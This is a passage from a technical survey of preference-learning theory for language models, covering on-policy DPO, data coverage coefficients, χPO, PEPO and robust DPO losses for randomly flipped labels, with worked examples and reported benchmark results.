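More informative feedback does not help with responses that the data-collecting policy almost never produces, but sampling from the latest policy can, because each improvement makes good responses more common in the next batch. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this for a repeated form of DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Each round samples pairs from the current policy, obtains Bradley–Terry labels for them and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch,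 always with the original reference policy in the loss.

The analysis covers log-linear policies with features of length at most 1. Let r_k be a bound on the distance between the learned and target weights after k rounds, and let R be its starting value. C(r) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r. It compares how much the features vary under the two policies, equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). One round gives

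r_{k+1}² ≤ q·C(r_k),

where q is proportional to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller error improves coverage, which reduces the next error. The table shows this for the worst case C(r) = e^(2r), with R = 3 and q = 0.005.

| Round | Coverage factor of the sampling policy | Error bound after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

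If all four batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would give an error of 0.71. The first step succeeds only if the batches are large enough. With batches a fifth as large, the first-round bound would be 3.2, above the initial 3.

The general theorem requires a batch size n above a multiple of C(R). With β about 1/R, the error bound then shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches order R/√n. To reach an error of a, the method needs batches of order max(R²/a², C(R)) and about log(R/a) rounds. Kim and colleagues also construct problems on which every method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least about C(R)/a² pairs. For C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and a = 0.1, ignoring constants, sampling only from the starting policy requires at least a million pairs on those problems, while four rounds of fresh sampling require 40,000.

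The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. With 100 features, βR = 1, the most favourable feature covariance and a target of halving the error each round, its condition requires over 3 billion pairs per batch even when C(R) = 1. The theorem is instead useful for comparing fixed and fresh sampling.

Kim and colleagues tested that comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model supplying the labels. Three rounds of fresh sampling gave length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. Three epochs on a fixed set of pairs gave 41.3%. The fresh-sampling run also used about three times as many different pairs, so the experiment does not separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data.

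A similar theorem for squared-loss methods with noiseless scores has a floor of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, under a different definition of coverage. The error cannot fall below the reward model's own error, however many responses that model scores.

### Whether to reset the reference policy

REBEL replaces its reference policy every round, while the repeated DPO above keeps the original. Kim and colleagues consider this replacement a flaw because, as with IPO, it can eventually concentrate the policy on the top response. Such a policy maximises the score but misses the KL-regularised target, which keeps some probability on other good responses.

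One remedy is to subtract γ log[π_t(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] from the reward in each round. In the earlier example with a reward difference of 0.5, the log-odds then converge to 0.5/γ, which is 10 for γ = 0.05, instead of growing without bound. Gao and colleagues used this correction with γ = 0.05 for summarisation but set γ to zero for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Huang and colleagues defend resetting the reference policy because their goal is the highest expected reward. With a fixed reference, a nearly optimal reward requires a weak KL penalty, whereas resetting allows a strong penalty in each round without tying the final policy to the starting one. They construct a problem in which the starting policy gives the best response with probability at least 1/6, but ordinary policy-gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises. This example concerns gradient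 ascent on expected reward, so it does not show that a squared loss with a fixed reference would fail in the same way.

In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while the corrected version reached 44.1% in the fifth. These differences are small, since the standard error of a win rate near 43% on the benchmark's 805 prompts is about 1.7 points. Repeated DPO used only the sign of each score difference and reached 45.4% in three rounds with the same reward model. So these experiments did not reproduce the finding of Gao and colleagues that using the size of the difference helps in summarisation.

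## The quality of the trained policy when the data are fixed

Sampling new responses lets annotators or a reward model correct a policy that drifts towards overrated responses. With a fixed data set, a score that is accurate on the sampled pairs can still lead the policy to a response that the data barely cover.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data-collecting policy produces them with probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, so about two of every 1,000 pairs contain C. If C wins both of those comparisons, which happens 7% to 14% of the time depending on its opponents, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed, say 2. If the estimates for A and B are exact, the root-mean-square error in the score difference is only 0.09 on new pairs from the same source. But a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response picks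 C and gets a reward of 0, when it could have got 1.

### Coverage for one policy and for all policies

Write μ for the data-collecting policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = Σ π(y|x)² / μ(y|x),

summed over responses and averaged over prompts. It equals the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses from π, so a low value means good coverage. The table gives it for five policies in the example.

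| Policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1.7 |
| Always B | 2.5 |
| A 99% of the time, C 1% | 1.7 |
| A 90% of the time, C 10% | 11 |
| Always C | 1,000 |

Single-policy coverage is the coefficient of one comparison policy π⋆. All-policy coverage is the largest coefficient in the policy class, which is 1,000 here. The REBEL theorem instead used the largest ratio of π⋆ to the comparison distribution, which is never smaller than the corresponding average.

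The coefficient C(π) measures how much an error can grow when the policy changes from μ to π. Let ε² be the mean squared error in the score difference on fresh pairs from μ. Replacing one response in each pair with a response from π reweights the errors by π/μ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error by √(C(π)ε²). In the example, the bound is 0.12 for the policy that always chooses A and 2.8 for the policy that always chooses C, whose actual error is 2.0.

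A policy π̂ that maximises the estimated reward can fall short of π⋆ because the estimate underrates π⋆ or because it overrates π̂. Writing J for true expected reward, this gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π⋆)ε²) + √(C(π̂)ε²).

Nobody knows π̂ in advance, so a guarantee for this method has to assume the worst coefficient in the class. Pessimism removes the dependence on π̂ for linear rewards, but the explicit subtraction it requires is impractical for a large network.

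*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO needs data that cover all policies. Even if the data cover every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, DPO can return a policy outside that set, because its loss does not measure how much probability moves to responses that were not sampled. RLHF samples from the policy during training, and its KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy produces responses that the reference policy never produces.

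### Reward fitting and DPO under linear rewards

Nika and colleagues compare the two routes when the data cover every direction reasonably well. The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is linear in d_R features. Policies are log-linear in d_P features, the reference policy belongs to the same class, and the policy features can express every linear reward. Let K be the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference. With exact optimisation, the policy suboptimality is of order

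√(d_R/n) + βK for RLHF, and d_P/(βn) + βK for DPO.

The βK term is the bias from the KL penalty. The orders omit a constant that grows exponentially with the reward range, and a coverage factor that grows when the pairs do not cover some direction. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, this factor is of order √n, so the RLHF bound does not shrink as n grows.

RLHF's statistical term does not depend on β, so β can be close to zero. For DPO, increasing β reduces d_P/(βn) but increases βK. Their sum is smallest at β = √(d_P/(Kn)), where each term equals √(Kd_P/n), so for fixed K the bound is of order √(d_P/n). The table shows this trade-off for d_P = 100, n = 10,000 and K = 4, ignoring constants.

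| β | Statistical term | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Nika and colleagues conclude that at fixed β, and ignoring the bias, DPO does better when n is much larger than the dimension and RLHF does better when n is smaller. But if the reward and policy use the same features and no constraint on the weights is binding, fitting a reward and then optimising the policy exactly gives the same policy as DPO. In that case both bounds apply to the same policy, and their different rates come from the proofs.

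The faster rate has the same explanation for both routes. A policy's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimum. An error e in the reward changes log-probabilities by e/β, and for small errors the divergence is about half the variance of e/β. The shortfall is therefore about Var(e)/(2β), which is of order d/(βn) because Var(e) is of order d/n.

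The difference in dimension matters more. If the reward depends on 10 features and the policy has 1,000, fitting a separate reward model requires estimating far fewer parameters. For language models, n is usually smaller than either dimension. Nika and colleagues count this in favour of RLHF, but √(d_R/n) is then greater than 1, which is the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

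### When the policy class cannot express the reward

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that differs from the best linear one by up to ε_app. The RLHF bound gains a constant 2ε_app, which more data do not reduce. The DPO bound gains the smaller of 2ε_app and a term of order

β KL(π_θ⋆ ‖ π⋆_β),

where π⋆_β is the unrestricted optimum of the KL-regularised objective and π_θ⋆ is the best log-linear policy. They argue that DPO can make this term vanish by lowering β as n grows.

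Their set-up assumes that π⋆_β is itself log-linear, so the divergence is zero and only the reward class is too small. If the policy class is also too small, lowering β does not generally help. As β falls, π⋆_β concentrates on the best response, while a log-linear policy with bounded weights keeps some probability on worse ones. The divergence then grows like 1/β, and its product with β approaches the gap between the highest expected reward and the highest that the policy class can achieve.

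DPO may not find the best policy in its class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that, with unlimited labels, DPO picks the policy whose implied preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights make no difference if some policy in the class represents the true reward. Otherwise, they can determine which response ranks highest.

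In the paper's three-response example, described earlier with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, unbalanced comparisons led DPO to an expected reward of 0.895, below the uniform reference policy's 1.0. At the same β of 1, RLHF with an accurate reward would have chosen the responses with probabilities of 66%, 9% and 25%, for an expected reward of 1.42. Its expected reward cannot fall below the reference policy's, because keeping the reference policy incurs no KL penalty. RLHF also weights responses by how often the policy produces them, whereas DPO weights pairs by how often they were compared.

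The paper presents the example as proof that all-policy coverage is not sufficient for DPO, because a coefficient measured against a uniform policy over three responses cannot exceed 3. However, independent draws from a uniform policy would make all three pairs equally common. In the unbalanced data, the best response fills only 10 of 120 places, so its coefficient is 12, and in the paper's general version the imbalance can grow without limit. The example does show that more labels in the same proportions would not help.

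The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the DPO score of each response in the data. A penalty pushes these numbers towards combinations that would not change the first step RLHF takes from the reference policy. In the example, the rewards (2, 1, 0) split into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the policy's single parameter can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which it cannot. The δ values account for the second part, so the comparison counts no longer distort the parameter. At β = 1 the expected reward is 1.20 for any counts that link all three responses. The match with RLHF becomes exact only for large β.

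After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with AuxDPO, compared with 31.7% for IPO, 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% before training. The theory does not fully explain this gain. A network with far more weights than sampled responses usually has linearly independent gradients at those responses. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, so AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit over DPO would then have to come from enforcing the constraint loosely.

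A poor reference policy can lead to a wrong ranking even when the policy class is large enough. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the RLHF optimum itself favours the worse of two responses if the reference policy's log-odds for it over the better one exceed the reward difference divided by β. With an unrestricted policy class and unlimited data, DPO has the same optimum, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimise different objectives in this case. Their remedy changes the optimum by adding an explicit constraint on the ranking.

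### Why a KL penalty is too weak

KL regularisation should keep the policy near responses whose rewards the data can estimate, but the KL divergence grows much more slowly than the coverage coefficient, because it averages the logarithm of π/μ while the coefficient averages the ratio itself. A policy that always chooses a response with probability 0.001 under μ has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a coverage coefficient of 1,000. If that probability is one in a million, the KL divergence doubles and the coefficient rises to a million.

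Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a penalty based on the χ² divergence,

D = ½ Σ μ(y|x) ( π(y|x)/μ(y|x) − 1 )².

Expanding the square gives C(π) = 1 + 2D, so this penalty acts directly on the coverage coefficient. The table shows the opening example under both kinds of regularisation, using the mistaken score of 2 for C.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | True expected reward |
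|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.03 |
| KL | 0.5 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.89 |
| KL and χ² | 0.1 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.98 |

A strong enough KL penalty also limits the probability of C to 1%, but it leaves much more probability on B, whose reward can be estimated accurately from the data.

### χPO and its guarantee

Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in DPO. Where DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses

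φ(z) = z + log z.

The loss on a pair with ratios z_w and z_l is −log σ( βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ), with the difference clipped at twice the reward range R. The function φ is the derivative of the mixed penalty, as log z is the derivative of the KL penalty up to a constant. The term that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels, as it does in the derivation of DPO.

The χ² penalty alone would not work in this derivation because it can make the optimal probability of a response exactly zero, and the formula that recovers the reward from the policy then fails. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee when its weight is any positive number up to 1.

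For rewards between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β), while the mixed optimum can multiply it by at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. The limit applies to whole responses, so for a 500-token text, an 11-fold rise amounts to making each token about 0.5% more likely.

The main theorem assumes that the reference policy collected the data, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class Π contains the optimum for the mixed penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class implies a reward difference above V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality against every comparison policy π⋆ is at most a constant times

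V e^(2R) √( C(π⋆) log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + β C(π⋆) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

The final bound does not depend on C(π̂), the coverage of the learned policy. The proof shows that π̂ maximises its own implied reward minus the penalty. This subtracts roughly βC(π̂) from the earlier error bound, leaving ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂), which is at most ε²/(4β) for any C(π̂). The penalty also applies to π⋆, which adds a bias of βC(π⋆).

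With the best β, only the first term matters, up to a constant factor. That β depends on C(π⋆), which a developer doesn't know. Choosing β without C(π⋆) replaces C(π⋆) in the first term with its square, so the required sample grows a hundredfold when C(π⋆) is 100.

The first term grows exponentially with the reward range R. With R = 1, V = 2, C(π⋆) = 2, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, it is 0.86 for 10,000 pairs, ignoring the unstated constant. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 730,000 pairs. With R = 5 and V = 10, reaching 0.1 takes about 200 million times as many. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model.

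The χPO experiment started from Pythia-1B and tested the method on summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives win rates averaged over three training runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
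| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the difference is within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage here is that it tolerates long training and a small β much better. Part of this advantage is expected, because the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO. χPO can also deteriorate, and it drops to 48.0% after four epochs.

### Adding a supervised term to DPO

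Another proposed remedy for poor coverage adds a term to DPO that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to responses from the reference policy, as in supervised fine-tuning. The objective to maximise becomes the average of log σ(βh) plus αβ times the average of log π(y|x) over reference responses, where α sets the weight of the added term.

The argument for this term starts from pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function among those that fit the data well. This is a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards. If the order is reversed, the best policy for each reward has the familiar closed form, and substituting it produces DPO with the supervised term. The minimax theorem justifies the reversal if the class of reward functions is convex, which classes of neural networks usually aren't.

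Huang and colleagues construct a case where the reversal fails. The reference policy produces a safe response with probability 1/2, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a poor fourth response the rest of the time. The safe response has reward 1/2. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the class contains only two reward functions, one for each way of assigning these two rewards. With probability at least 6%, no rare response appears among the n pairs. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well and give the same supervised term, whatever the value of α, so an unlucky tie-break selects the wrong one.

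With 10,000 pairs and β = 0.05, DPO then gives the worthless rare response a probability of 69% and loses 0.34 relative to always choosing the safe response. The supervised term does not change these results. With the same wrong reward function and β = 0.01, χPO gives the worthless response a probability of 0.2% and loses about 0.001.

If the class were convex, it would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 1/2. The solution to the reversed problem is the reward under which the best policy achieves the least, so it would be a reward that favours neither rare response over the safe one.

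A larger β also helps in this example, where DPO loses only 0.01 at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues therefore add another prompt, on which a large β increases the loss. In the combined problem the loss is at least 1/16 for β up to 1/(2 log n), and at least log 2/(16 log n) for larger β, again with probability at least 6%. The second bound shrinks extremely slowly, but it is small, about 0.005 for 10,000 pairs. Even if the constant in χPO's 1/√n rate were 1, the proved advantage would begin only at about 65,000 pairs. The result rules out a general guarantee at the usual rate for the supervised term under single-policy coverage, but it doesn't imply that the term is useless on ordinary data.

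### Why general preferences need more coverage

These guarantees rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences are not assumed to come from a reward, a natural goal is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against other policies. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find it. They construct two problems in which the minimax winner is at most twice as likely as the data-collecting policy to choose any given response. For every algorithm and sample size, on at least one of these problems, the strongest opponent of the learned policy beats it at least 53% of the time on average.

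For example, suppose the data contain only responses A and B, in equal shares, and annotators prefer each half the time. In one possible case, A beats an unseen response C 75% of the time and C always beats B. In the other, A and B swap roles. The minimax winner always chooses A in the first case and B in the second. The data cover both responses well but look the same in both cases, so the winner can't be identified from them. The safest policy gives all three responses equal probability, and some response still beats it 58% of the time.

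Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between A and B means that they have equal rewards, so C must do equally well against both. Without that model, judging whether a policy is good requires data on its strongest rivals as well as on the policy itself.

Huang and colleagues also give an iterative version of χPO for general preferences. It fits a preference model to the data by least squares and then trains the policy against its own earlier versions. The guarantee is useful if, for every policy, the data cover a nearly optimal rival, a weaker condition than coverage of all policies.

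### PEPO: pessimism from disagreement

χPO needs to know μ, because it uses the reference probability of a response as a measure of how well the data cover it. Public data sets often violate this assumption. The responses in UltraFeedback come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot compute.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, has three steps.

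1. Split the preference data into L disjoint subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss, −log σ(βh + λ). The positive shift λ reduces the lead that a given win rate implies.
3. Give each response a final probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

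Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Without the correction, taking the smaller probability for each gives 60%, 10% and 5%, which sum to 75%. Dividing by this sum gives 80%, 13% and 7%. A gains probability because the policies agree on it.

The method can draw a response from one of the policies and accept it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. This avoids summing the minima over all possible texts, which is infeasible. In the example, accepting a response takes 1.33 draws on average, and this number grows as the policies disagree more.

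Taking the minimum of the L estimates gives a pessimistic estimate because label noise is independent across the subsets. A single estimate may overrate a response by chance, but all L estimates are much less likely to do so. More subsets reduce this risk further but leave less data for each policy, so the best L is the smallest one that makes the minimum reliably pessimistic.

The theorem covers the tabular setting, with finite numbers of prompts |X| and responses |Y| and a separate probability for every combination. With probability of order 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors and powers of R, the suboptimality in the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

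√( C(π⋆) e^R |X| |Y|² log(1/δ)/n ).

PEPO achieves this without requiring μ or C(π⋆) to be known. A companion bound falls like 1/(βn), which is better for large β, but it depends on the largest ratio of π⋆ to μ instead of C(π⋆). In the same setting, χPO's bound grows only with |X||Y|, but χPO requires μ to be known, and if C(π⋆) is unknown, its bound contains C(π⋆)².

In a simulation with three responses, the data-collecting policy chose the best response 93% of the time, while the reference policy chose it 0.025% of the time and put nearly all its probability on a worse one. PEPO still learned to choose the best response, but χPO failed to because it treated that response as poorly covered. When the reference policy matched the data-collecting policy, PEPO and χPO both outperformed DPO.

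Barla and colleagues also trained language models on UltraFeedback, using a small set of additional weights for each ensemble member and keeping the main network fixed. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate levelled off instead. Its ensemble had three members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at each method's best epoch.

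| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the gains of 4 to 5 points over χPO are probably real on this benchmark. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also performed well with Yi-34B. Adding members to the ensemble takes little extra memory but slows generation. PEPO also produces an ensemble rather than a single network, so it suits the last stage of training better than an intermediate one.

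### From tables to language models

The tabular theorem shows that a DPO-like method can work without either all-policy coverage or knowledge of μ. The sample sizes in the theorem do not carry over to language models. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses per prompt, R = 1 and C(π⋆) = 2, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 160 million pairs at 95% confidence, even ignoring constants and hidden logarithms. The theorem also sets the number of members, L, at 51 for this problem, while the language-model experiments used two or three.

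The proof assumes that repeated comparisons of the same two responses are spread evenly over the subsets, so that every member estimates the same quantity from its own labels. In preference data for language models, most pairs occur only once. Only one member is trained on each of these pairs, and the others score the two responses by generalising from different text. A table with no shared parameters cannot generalise in this way, so the theorem does not address the mechanism that the language-model results depend on.

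Shared parameters also introduce errors that are not independent even when the data are split. All members start from the same network and learn from the same kind of annotator. If that network tends to generalise from "detailed answers are good" to "long answers are good", every member may overrate long, empty answers, and so will the minimum. The large experiments also applied PEPO token by token for speed, while the theorem concerns minima over whole responses.

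χPO's theorem does allow general policy classes, including neural networks, but it requires the reference policy to be the source of the data. Barla and colleagues list a DPO-like method that combines general policy classes, an unknown data-collecting policy and single-policy coverage as an open problem.

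## Labels flipped at random or corrupted

The guarantees so far assume that every label is drawn from the annotators' preference probability. Real data sets also contain mistakes, and the damage they do depends on how they arise. Theorists mostly use three models of these mistakes.

- Constant-rate flips. Every label has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the intended one, whatever the pair. A slip of the mouse is an example.
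- Pair-dependent flips. The probability of a mistake varies with the prompt and the responses. Annotators may err more often on technical questions, or when the worse answer is longer.
- Adversarial corruption. Someone who wants to influence the model controls a fraction α of the labels, and may inspect the data before setting them.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

The labellers OpenAI hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). In a 2023 study of chatbot answers by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Papers on noisy labels quote similar figures as noise rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a usual range of 20% to 40%, and *How Well Can Preference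 Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates above 25% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Both take their figures from earlier work.

The rate at which annotators agree doesn't determine how many labels are wrong. Suppose two annotators label a pair independently, and each favours the first response with probability q. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% for q = 0.84. This value of q could mean that 84% of annotators prefer the first response and nobody makes a mistake, or that everybody prefers it and 16% of the labels are flipped. Collecting more labels on the same pair would give a more precise estimate of q but would not separate the two explanations. If the flip rate is constant across pairs, the labels give only an upper limit on it, which is the smallest minority share on any pair.

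High agreement doesn't rule out mistakes. Two annotators who both mistake length for quality can agree on the wrong answer, and a language model can repeat a wrong judgement every time. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. Some of that uncertainty comes from stable differences between annotators, which no correction for flips can remove.

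### What constant-rate flips do to IPO and DPO

With flip rate ε, the recorded preference probability is

p_ε = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so 2p_ε − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1).

Flips move every preference probability towards 1/2 by the same proportion, and so do the same to win rates, which are averages of these probabilities. IPO's optimal log-ratio difference is the difference between two win rates, divided by β. For unrestricted policies, flips therefore multiply every log-ratio difference by exactly 1 − 2ε and leave the order of the responses unchanged. In the earlier example of an 80% preference at β = 0.1, a flip rate of 0.2 reduces h from 3 to 1.8 and the odds from 20:1 to about 6:1.

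A developer who knows ε can restore the original optimum by replacing β with β(1 − 2ε), which is 0.06 here. This makes the targets larger, which also magnifies the label noise. The least-squares bound on IPO's squared error grows from d/(4β²n) to d/(4β²(1 − 2ε)²n).

The logistic loss uses log-odds, which do not all shrink by the same factor. The table shows the effect of ε = 0.2 when the intended preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

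| Reward difference | Intended preference | Recorded preference | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 |

If three responses have scores 0, 1 and 2, the recorded log-odds are 0.57 for each neighbouring pair and 0.99 for the outer pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the outer figure must equal the sum of the other two, 1.14, so no set of scores fits the flipped data. No recorded log-odds can exceed log 4, about 1.39, because at least 20% of the labels on every pair favour the worse response.

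With randomly flipped labels, DPO still orders the responses correctly if all pairs are equally common, because its minimiser then ranks them by total wins. It can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the data compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. An unrestricted DPO policy matches the log-odds of the recorded labels for each pair. It places A above D by 1.36 and B above D by 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, through C, so it ranks B above A regardless of the number of labels. Without flips, DPO would recover the right order. IPO would put B first even without flips, because these comparisons violate its assumption that responses are drawn independently.

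### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss itself. Write u = βh for the recorded winner's lead and L(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) for the DPO loss. Their loss subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label:

L_rob(u) = [ (1 − ε)L(u) − εL(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε).

To see that it removes the bias, let a be the DPO loss for the intended label and b the loss for its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε it is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. In the average, the terms in b cancel and those in a leave

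[ (1 − ε)² − ε² ]a = (1 − 2ε)a.

Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives a. The expected robust loss on flipped labels therefore equals the DPO loss on clean ones. The argument does not depend on the logistic function, so it also applies to IPO, the hinge loss and separate reward models.

Since L(−u) − L(u) = u, the robust loss simplifies to L(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε), which is the DPO loss plus a constant push towards a larger lead. An earlier heuristic, Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), averages the losses for the two labels with weights 1 − ε and ε, which gives L(u) + εu. The added term pushes towards a smaller lead, which limits overconfidence but does not correct for the flips. If 80% of the intended labels favour one response and ε = 0.2, 68% of the recorded labels favour it. With unlimited data, robust DPO recovers the 80% preference, while cDPO converges to 61%.

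For log-linear policies, the main theorem bounds the parameter error in the data-weighted norm, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ))/n ) / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ),

plus a small regularisation term. As before, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted score differences. Flips divide the useful signal by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of pairs needed grows by the square of that factor: 2.8-fold at ε = 0.2, 25-fold at ε = 0.4 and 100-fold at ε = 0.45. For neural policies the bound contains a further term that does not vanish as n grows.

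For evenly matched responses, random flips reduce the Fisher information per label by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − 2ε)². The loss is greater when the two rewards are far apart. At a reward difference of 5 and ε = 0.2, a label carries about 68 times less information than a clean one, because flipped labels far outnumber labels that correctly record a preference for the lower-reward response. The theorem accounts for this extra loss only through its factor γ, which is already pessimistic.

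Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on policy suboptimality also contains a term of order n^(−1/4), unless the feature differences in the data span every direction. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improved the rate for the same method to n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Both results require the data to cover all policies.

The correction makes the loss noisier. The variance of L_rob over the random flip is ε(1 − ε)u²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.44u² at ε = 0.2 and 6u² at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) to bound the variance, but this shrinks the signal by the same factor and leaves the minimiser unchanged.

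The robust loss has a further problem when a flexible network is trained on one label per pair, because it falls without limit as the lead grows, whereas the DPO loss on a pair can't fall below zero. The robust loss's gradient weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO at the start of training. The theorem avoids the problem by bounding the parameters, but in practice early stopping is needed instead.

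Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The task was favourable, since the researchers had removed pairs whose rewards were close.

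### Putting the flips into the likelihood

A more direct approach keeps maximum likelihood and puts the flips into the model. The loss is then

−log[ (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u) ].

Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. But its minimiser is still correct, since matching p_ε with the bracketed expression gives σ(u) = p. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that the likelihood is also statistically near-optimal. They combine it with χPO and bound the policy suboptimality by a constant times

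κ · √( log(|Π|/δ)/n ) / (1 − 2ε), with κ = e^(2R)(V/R)√C(π⋆).

The reward range R, the limit V on implied reward differences and the coverage coefficient C(π⋆) are the same as in χPO's original bound. The dependence on ε and n is the best possible, so this rate does not require the de-biased loss.

The likelihood loss is also bounded. At ε = 0.2 it lies between 0.22 and 1.61, and its gradient shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label, which is desirable if the label is probably flipped. However, the loss is no longer convex in the score difference, so training can converge to a poor solution.

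Wang and colleagues derive the same loss, up to a constant, under the name unbiased DPO (UDPO). They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's dialogue data (HH) and on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), flipping up to 40% of the labels on top of any existing mistakes. They used GPT-5 to compare the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. One baseline, Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

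| Method | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flips | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
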